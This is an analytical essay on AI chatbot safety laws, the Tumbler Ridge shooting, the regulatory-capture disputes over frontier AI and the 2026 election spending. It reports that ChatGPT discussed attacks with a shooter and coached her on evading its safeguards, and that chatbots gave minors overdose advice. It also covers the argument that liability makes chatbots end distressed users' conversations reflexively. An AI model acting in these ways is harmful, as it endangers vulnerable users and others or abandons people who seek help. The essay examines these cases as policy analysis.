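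Marc Miller, the minister responsible for a planned online safety bill, was more restrained. He said he wouldn't tie the bill to the shooting. He acknowledged a "legitimate thirst for easier answers" but doubted there were any while the police were still investigating. His response was close to what critics of legislating after tragedies would want from a minister.

The bill the government introduced in June, C-34 or the Safe Social Media Act, covered AI chatbots. Companies would have to follow a crisis protocol when a user expresses a wish to commit violence or self-harm, but they would have no duty to inform the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wanted a national threshold for reporting threats and said the bill fell short, according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids 'promising'* (2026). Miller replied that OpenAI did have a protocol for reporting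 threats and "just made an egregious human error."

His answer is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI says it applied its threshold and decided the messages fell below it. If employees also argued about whether to call the police, nobody had overlooked the messages. A law could have set a lower threshold, but Miller's bill would leave the threshold to the companies, or perhaps to a future regulator.

There are good reasons to be careful about lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer, told Global News that a low threshold would stigmatize harmless people and a high one would miss genuine threats. Suppose that one in 10,000 users flagged for violent messages would go on to attack someone (the number is invented). If companies had to report all of them, then for every real attacker the police would receive reports on 9,999 people who were writing thrillers,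 venting or showing off. A sensible threshold would have to depend on details such as a named target or access to weapons.

In late September, the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public account of what the attacker had written to ChatGPT. She had opened a second account after the ban. Mark Follman, who reviewed large parts of both accounts, reported that the chatbot discussed guns and attacks with her, explained why her first account had been flagged, and advised her how to avoid its safeguards. It sometimes refused, but she got around the refusals. OpenAI wouldn't tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.

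If Follman's report is accurate, it further undermines Miller's explanation, because one human error in June 2025 doesn't explain months of conversations on a second account. It is harder to say whether those conversations made the attack more likely or deadlier. The attacker had discussed violence with ChatGPT long before, and the report can't show what she would have done without ChatGPT.

Sharma responded by asking Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to create "a clearer pathway for human and corporate accountability for the actions of AI." Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* reports that she hadn't received an answer and was speaking as a candidate in a provincial election. She doesn't seem to have said what the new offense would be. She reasoned that companies would behave differently if they faced prosecution, which is plausible, but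 a prosecutor would still need to prove who knew what. The province, survivors and witnesses are also suing OpenAI for negligence.

Her party lost the election. In November, after a second Mother Jones report, she called on the incoming Conservative premier to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing Ottawa, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

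Canada has not yet enacted any such law. C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). OpenAI has changed some of its practices without a new law. It now has a direct contact at the national police force's cybercrime center, and says that under its current rules it would report the account it banned in 2025. The reporting change is probably the most relevant to the shooting, but OpenAI can reverse it at any time.

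By then Miller had also changed his approach. According to MediaPolicy.ca, he defended the bill to the committee by arguing that online hate does real damage, and cited the shooting, suicides and self-harm as examples. In February he had declined to use the shooting to support a bill that might at least have dealt with chatbots. Hate on social media is not what made OpenAI's role a scandal, and although hateful material may also have influenced the attacker, Miller would need to show that. The bill's best-known measure, a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, wouldn't have affected an 18-year-old on ChatGPT.

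### The objection that such laws backfire

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* makes the most detailed case against such laws. It draws on an essay by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. By their count, more than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and most of them are anxious or lonely rather than in acute danger. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek professional help. Even specialists often can't tell which patients will attempt suicide, so a company can't predict which conversations will lead to a lawsuit. Its safest policy is to answer any sign of distress with a crisis line number or end the conversation.

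Both responses can do harm, according to Miers and Yeh. A user who already knows about the crisis line may feel dismissed or ashamed, and one whose chatbot ends the conversation may go somewhere with no safeguards. They say this happened on social media, where companies under pressure from regulators hid discussions of suicide and people moved elsewhere. They therefore want some protection from lawsuits for companies that make a serious attempt to help. Their model is Section 230, the American law that lets websites moderate what users post without becoming liable for all of it.

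Techdirt overstates what California's SB 243 does. A person can sue under the law only if a company broke its rules and the violation injured them. It isn't enough that someone later links a conversation to harm. The law also doesn't require companies to end conversations, so a chatbot could give the crisis number and continue the conversation. But SB 243 still allows other kinds of lawsuit, and a claim like the Raines', which could cost OpenAI far more than $1,000, probably affects its lawyers' advice more than SB 243 does.

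There is some evidence that lawsuits and bad publicity can make companies withdraw their chatbots from sensitive conversations, much as Techdirt fears, even without a new law. Soon after the Raines sued, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would direct people to human help instead of engaging, and Meta announced that its chatbots would stop talking to teenagers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, according to The Irish Times' *A teenage suicide in the US might prove a tipping point*. Both companies acted before California's governor signed SB 243. Nobody has shown whether the teenagers affected are now safer.

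The evidence that chatbots help is thinner than Techdirt suggests. Techdirt cites a study of 12-to-21-year-olds in which 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those said it was helpful. But users can find advice helpful that would alarm a clinician, and a survey can't include anyone who has died. A product can also help most of its users and endanger a few. It then makes sense to ask how the company treats those few, and whether it can do better without abandoning everyone else.

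Miers and Yeh also value AI companies' general practice of not contacting the police, because it lets people speak frankly. This helps people who are ashamed of suicidal thoughts. British Columbia wants to change that policy after Tumbler Ridge. A law could treat threats to other people differently from suicidal thoughts, as the rules for therapists often do, so most of the people Miers and Yeh have in mind could still speak in confidence.

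Free-speech groups worry about how such laws would affect adults. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that if people can sue over a chatbot's effect on the most vulnerable users, companies will treat every adult as though they were on suicide watch. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that platforms afraid of fines could suppress lawful but controversial speech. It said C-34 neither requires nor forbids this, according to CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026). These objections are weaker against New York's law, which applies to minors, than against a duty that covers everyone.

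Supporters of the laws answer that companies have already had the chance to act voluntarily. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a pediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the Canadian committee that social media and chatbots were "the largest fully unregulated clinical trial manipulating the human brain". She said chatbots had given children detailed advice about overdoses. When a Conservative MP pointed out that her institute had published a report saying age bans could be counterproductive, she replied that the report had considered a ban by itself, whereas C-34 would add a regulator, rules on safe design and a way for children to return once platforms were safe. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026) notes that the patients she described were composites, so her testimony can't show how common such cases are.

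Her comparison with a clinical trial is partly apt but generous, because a trial would measure the results. Hepburn also asked for better mental health services, which Techdirt presumably supports too. Without them, a child whom a chatbot refers to professional help may end up on a waiting list.

Senator Richard Blumenthal gave a legislator's version of the reply when the GUARD Act passed in committee. According to his office, he said he was done with companies' "trust us" and thanked the parents for trying "to take some good from the pain that they have suffered." He has a strong case on trust. Given what ChatGPT reportedly wrote to Adam, it is hard to argue that fear of liability had made OpenAI too cautious. But legislators can't work out which rule to write from distrust of a company alone, and Techdirt's warning about badly designed protocols still applies.

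### Who asked for these laws

The Irish Times column compares Adam's death to Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. Sinclair worked undercover in a meatpacking plant and published the book in 1906 to improve conditions for the workers, but his readers were more upset about what was in their food. The columnist thinks activists who had spent two years asking for accurate AI and proper handling of data might similarly get regulation because of a teenager's death.

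The column overstates Sinclair's success when it says that he largely got the changes he wanted. The federal laws that followed in 1906 dealt with meat inspection and food labeling, and did little for the workers. Outrage led to reform of the things that had outraged people. If the comparison holds, people who publicize a chatbot-linked death in the hope of stopping superintelligence or getting rules on biased hiring software should instead expect crisis-line notices and rules about flattery, which are roughly what California and New York passed.

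Nate Soares and others who fear extinction are therefore in Sinclair's position, but the parents aren't, because they asked for safer chatbots for children and legislators gave them part of that. Child-safety groups did much of the campaigning. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California and Common Sense Media supported SB 243, and an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, applauded the GUARD Act. No AI safety organization testified at the Senate hearing.

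AI safety advocates may still have helped in less visible ways. The Associated Press notes that Hochul signed New York's law amid growing warnings about existential risk, and those warnings may have made some legislators more willing to vote for any AI bill. But there is little public evidence that people who fear extinction used these deaths to get the chatbot laws passed. The campaigners who used the deaths most effectively wanted laws about chatbots and children, and many had lost a child. The charge of exploitation fits Miller's remark about Tumbler Ridge better than it fits these campaigners.

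The dates also weaken the distraction claim. California passed its audit requirement and New York its ban in September and October 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation had made extinction a major news story. Legislators could evidently deal with a present harm even then. They might have done more about other present harms, such as discrimination, in a calmer period, but teenagers' deaths may have drawn as much attention away from discrimination as warnings about extinction did.

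Hawley, for example, heard the warnings and wasn't distracted by them. In late September he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us." He proposed making companies liable when they recklessly design agents that cause damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He clearly shared the critics' suspicion that executives use talk of catastrophe to avoid responsibility, and it made him want more regulation.

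Politicians can also offer child safety laws in exchange for blocking other AI laws. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks and the NO FAKES Act. Depending on its terms, such a deal could protect children while removing state rules on discrimination or catastrophic risk. Supporters of those rules would then have lost them because of popular concern about a present harm, and fear of extinction would have played no part.

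A Utah bill was meant to address both kinds of danger. It would have required the largest developers to publish a general safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, a plan for protecting children. A House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the senate.

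## The accusation in disputes over frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to take steps such as writing safety plans, reporting incidents and undergoing audits. Fear of existential risk has shaped these laws more than any other kind of AI law, so they are a good place to look for the effect of warnings on regulation. People who accuse AI companies and campaigners of criti-hype disagree about that effect. Some expect frightened legislators to pass far too many rules, while others think the warnings help companies avoid the rules they would dislike most.

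### Too many rules or too few

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) predicts that alarm about AI will produce too many laws. Thierer and Barkley work at the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, two think tanks that generally favor light regulation. The paper argues that news outlets compete for readers with ever more frightening stories about AI, and that politicians feel pressed to respond with bills aimed at whichever harm seems most prominent. In its view, drastic measures start to look reasonable if that harm is extinction, and it lists several that campaigners and academics had proposed: caps on computing power, licenses for developers, tracking devices in chips and a government monopoly on advanced research. The paper warns that fear could hold back AI, as it says fear of nuclear weapons held back nuclear power for decades.

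The paper cites Vinsel's essay and defines criti-hype as "overconfident doomsayers" accusing AI systems of atrocities. It counts both companies and nonprofits among the promoters of panic. In its account, a company calls its product almost godlike and boasts of how much it spends to tame it, while a nonprofit raises money to prevent the apocalypse.

Their evidence that panic had reached legislators is mostly a count of bills. Lawmakers had introduced over 90 AI bills by the middle of 2023, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. But they don't say how many of these related to extinction. They concede that most governments had not acted on the extreme proposals, and their examples of governments restricting AI, or threatening to, mostly involve other worries. Italy suspended ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted licenses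 for AI developers partly to protect privacy and children.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making in Europe, makes the opposite prediction. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American tobacco executives who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better strategy. In the spring of 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and talking about discrimination and deepfakes. Executives began to warn that their systems might end civilization. These warnings made the existing harms look minor and suggested that only the people who had built the systems could control them. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story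 worked than that they planned it together.

If he is right, we would expect politicians to neglect binding rules on present harms and accept voluntary promises about future ones. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

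The dates support his account less well than he suggests. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, after adding extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 draft. The Commission did not propose its main rollback until November 2025. The resulting law, which took effect in July 2026, postpones the duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those uses include hiring, so the delay does affect people facing discrimination now. But the Commission defended the delay as a way to simplify rules for European businesses, and the same law bans AI-generated intimate images. These events don't show that fear of extinction caused the delay.

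Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* similarly claims that Sam Altman promoted the idea of superintelligence when talk of regulation took off because the idea leads to rules that suit the industry. This and the technopanic paper agree that companies profit from exaggerating AI's power, but differ on whether the companies would like the laws that follow.

### Sacks and Anthropic

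The best-known version of the charge in American politics came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

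According to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Sacks was answering an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark compared AI to a creature in a fairytale, and 404 Media quotes him calling it "real and mysterious" and unlike "a simple and predictable machine". This vague metaphor doesn't reveal Anthropic's purpose, which was the subject of Sacks's claim. A skeptic could still reasonably ask what the metaphor means, because a company that tests its models for a living ought to be able to describe them more exactly.

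Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply didn't address the charge, though it may have been good diplomacy. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic and that Dario Amodei publicly rebutted Sacks's claims.

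Sacks repeated the accusation on a podcast in August 2026, after leaving his post, and this time Amodei answered more fully. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors." Many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

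This answers the part of the charge about start-ups well. California's SB 53, the frontier law that Anthropic had endorsed a month before Sacks's first post, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company with a dozen employees doesn't have to comply with them. Anthropic also can't have been behind most of the "frenzy", since state legislators had already introduced nearly 600 AI bills a year and a half earlier.

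Capture could still take other forms. A leading company might want rules that burden rivals of its own size, or companies that let anyone download their models, and it might support a mild law to prevent a harsher one. Amodei says he wants to leave room for downloadable models. Sacks warned of a government agency that would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", but neither SB 53 nor New York's frontier law requires approval before release.

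Kahn adds that a rule can help large companies and still be worth having. Restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people want to abolish kitchen inspections. Even if Sacks had shown that a law would benefit Anthropic, he would still have had to argue that it would harm the public.

### What the industry's political groups told voters

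In August 2025, some AI industry investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) quotes the PAC's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, on protecting consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". Hunt's accusation resembles Sacks's, but he accuses the PAC's opponents of fanaticism instead of greed.

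Voters were unlikely to hear the accusation in the group's advertising. The newspaper reports that the ads were to discuss subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if they never mentioned AI. The cryptocurrency industry had done well with this approach in 2024. It is hard to know whether an attack on "doomers" would have worked, but the group, which had more than $100 million to spend, evidently thought other subjects would win more votes.

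Anthropic funded the other side. In February 2026 it announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and is tied to three super PACs. WYSU (2026) quotes the company as saying that the group opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards." By April, Anthropic was the only donor the nonprofit had disclosed, and the law doesn't require it to name others, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't go to elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the wider network, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. People who suspect regulatory capture have a fair complaint here, because voters should be able to find out who pays for a campaign about AI safety.

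The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's frontier law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores says that Leading the Future's founders wanted to "make an example" of him so that no other politician would try to regulate AI. The group spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. Because his supporters spent nearly twice as much, his defeat is poor evidence that Leading the Future can buy an election. The defeat may still frighten other legislators, which was the stated aim.

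NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the whole cycle. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own figures, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won in November. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future's record looks much better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. But of twelve competitive races called by the next morning, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The AI groups' largest general-election bet, on a Republican senator in South Carolina, failed, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

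These results don't show that voters were worried about extinction. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasizes anger over data centers, which 43 cities voted to restrict. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but they could have been thinking of electricity bills, jobs or hacking.

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used the executives' warnings against them in his victory speech: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction". Sacks had cited fear-mongering as a reason to distrust regulation, but Ossoff treated the same warnings as a reason to distrust the companies. This is consistent with the idea that suspicion of the person giving a warning can increase support for rules, though experiments on the public have not yet tested it.

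### What happened to the laws

Both predictions can be checked against what governments did. The table covers three state bills and the agreement that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Measure | Outcome | Main contents | Company positions | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, outside audits, lawsuits by the state | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments | It would have been |
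| California's SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Anthropic endorsed it. Industry trade groups opposed it | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Industry groups opposed it, and Leading the Future attacked its author | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it | No |

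The distraction claim was part of the argument over SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the bill's design. He said it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He didn't dismiss the danger, and said California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

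Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was much less demanding. It dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and mainly makes companies publish their plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it, and Sacks made his charge two weeks later.

New York's final law was also weaker than the bill legislators had passed, with lower fines. Bores describes "furious pushback from the industry" and a clash with Governor Kathy Hochul's office. Hochul signed the law days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

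Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues therefore look wrong so far about frontier laws. By December 2026 neither state had banned a model, capped computing power or required a license. After three years of warnings, the enacted frontier laws were weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed. The accord that came out of September 2026, when talk of extinction was widespread, is legally unenforceable. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues could reply that opponents of panic, themselves included, helped prevent the worst laws, or that it is too early to judge. Democrats will control Congress from January, and some are eager to investigate. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Senator Ed Markey's remark that the companies will need "to plant new forests" for the subpoenas. But Hunt points out that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

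The White House accord fits Kayser-Bril's theory much better. Executives discussed the end of humanity for a month and then promised to supervise themselves. Trump called the agreement morally binding, and the Associated Press reported that he described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". Hawley, a Republican, made Kayser-Bril's argument that same month when he complained of talk about the end of the world from people who didn't want to be blamed for anything.

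The companies' lobbying is harder for Kayser-Bril to explain. If frontier laws were a convenient substitute for rules on discrimination, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047, and OpenAI's president would have had no reason to finance an attack on Bores. Kayser-Bril might answer that companies want the frightening talk without any law at all, but then we should see few new rules on present harms either. Yet in 2024, a year after the open letters, Colorado passed a law on discrimination by automated systems, and the chatbot laws followed in 2025 and 2026. Colorado later postponed its law, much as the EU postponed duties under its own law, so companies do sometimes get relief from rules on present harms. But they got it by lobbying openly about costs and competition, and it is unclear whether talk of extinction helped.

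Each theory overstates how much fear has influenced legislators. A governor's veto, the president's hostility to state laws and industry lobbying explain most of what happened to these four measures. Warnings about extinction probably helped put frontier laws on the agenda, since few people would have written SB 1047 without them, but they didn't determine what the laws required.

### Telling concern from capture

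Anthropic's support for SB 53 could reflect either sincere concern or self-interest. A company that feared its own technology would want its competitors to follow safety rules, but so would a company that hoped to burden them. Support for a law that costs the company little to follow is therefore weak evidence of either motive, as is a warning that serves the company's interests.

Complying with SB 53 took little extra work for Anthropic, which was already publishing safety plans when the bill passed. The $20 million gift was also small relative to the company's revenue, which Kahn reports had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by the summer of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million in under three hours. Quarreling with the White House probably hurt the company more, although it also made Anthropic look principled to customers and recruits.

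Better evidence would come from cases in which the two motives lead to different behavior:

- **Amendments.** A company's public endorsement matters less than what it asks legislators to remove. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and gave its qualified support after Wiener accepted some of them. It may have wanted a more workable bill or a weaker one. A record of what every company requested, clause by clause, would help to decide.
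- **Rules that hurt the company most.** Continued support for a rule that would delay Anthropic's own best model, while a rival's went on sale, would be strong evidence of sincerity. Dropping a rule once it began to bite would be evidence against.
- **Power for outsiders.** A company seeking an advantage would prefer to write its own safety plan and grade it. One that is afraid of its technology should accept inspectors it can't choose and lawsuits it might lose.

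How useful independent checks on AI would be to a company seeking regulatory capture depends on the details, as two California bills introduced in 2025 show. As introduced, SB 813 offered developers a voluntary certificate from a private body approved by the state, and certified developers would have a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and follow rules on conflicts of interest. A company seeking capture would find SB 813 attractive because of the legal protection, but would have little use for AB 1405.

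The campaign Bleeding the Future alleges that Leading the Future's donors have tried to secure legal immunity in case their AI kills large numbers of people, and cites Fortune's reporting on liability bills in Illinois. The campaign exists to oppose these donors, so its summary needs checking. But if executives warn that AI could kill everyone and also ask not to be held liable for a smaller disaster, the request is better evidence of their priorities than the warning.

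### Whether the two camps can work together

People who fear extinction from AI and people who campaign against its present harms both want AI companies held accountable, but each side has accused the other of helping the industry. Disconnect objects to journalists who treat belief in superintelligence as serious and skepticism as childish, and says that some AI safety advocates, including Hinton, have tended to ignore present problems. The technopanic paper mentions "heated arguments" between AI ethics and AI safety researchers and uses them to argue against strict regulation. It quotes Emily Bender's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from "actual harms", although Bender wants companies held responsible for all the damage their products do.

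The two sides of this quarrel have never disagreed about everything, though. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues describe interviews that Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec conducted with early signers of the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Most of those interviewed didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of, and many were far more concerned with current problems. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues treat this as an embarrassment for the campaign, but it could equally be described as an alliance between people who had different fears and supported the same demand.

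The clearest joint success came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety groups and organizations concerned with children, workers and civil rights had all opposed the ban. They wanted to protect different state laws, and none of them had to concede anything about superintelligence.

In 2026 the two camps more often pursued the same goals separately than together. Bores had help from both Public First and Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that was critical of the industry and had raised $5 million, according to Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*. Their support for the same candidate doesn't show that they coordinated. Bores talked about children, jobs and the environment as well as his safety law.

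Bleeding the Future asks politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. It claims more than 50 member organizations, including the climate group Sunrise and the immigrant groups Make the Road and Mijente, none of which was founded to prevent extinction. Citing the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, the campaign also accuses Leading the Future of running a false account, "Jonathan Doomer", that posed as an activist and called for political violence. The allegation is unproven, but it shows that a progressive coalition was willing to defend "doomers" against what it considered a smear.

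Money may divide the camps more than the insults do. Public First's donors have made fortunes from AI, and NDTV Profit describes both political networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". In North Carolina, a Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots, so critics focused on AI's present harms may benefit from her victory. Allam's supporters could still conclude that AI safety money is one more way for technology companies to choose voters' representatives.

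Many voters don't seem to recognize the division. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much people despise data centers and systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all."

Both camps could support at least four measures for their own reasons. Regulators would learn from incident reports about agents that break into other companies' systems and about chatbots that mishandle suicidal users. Auditors could test a model for dangerous abilities and for bias. Liability would make companies pay for either kind of harm, and employees who learn of a serious danger need protection from retaliation whatever the danger is. Reporting should also appeal to Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues, who want policy based on actual harms, because such policy requires a record of those harms.

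The disagreement could easily return when legislators write the definitions. SB 53's duty to report covers critical safety incidents, which are mostly events connected with death, injury or loss of control over a model. A hiring program that rejects older applicants wouldn't count. The law's whistleblower protections also focus on catastrophic risk. A critic of present harms who helped pass such a law could fairly call it a distraction, because its reporting system wouldn't cover the harms she cares about. AI safety advocates who want her help next time could offer to widen the definition. That would raise companies' costs and give them another reason to oppose the law, but it would also give many more people a reason to defend it.
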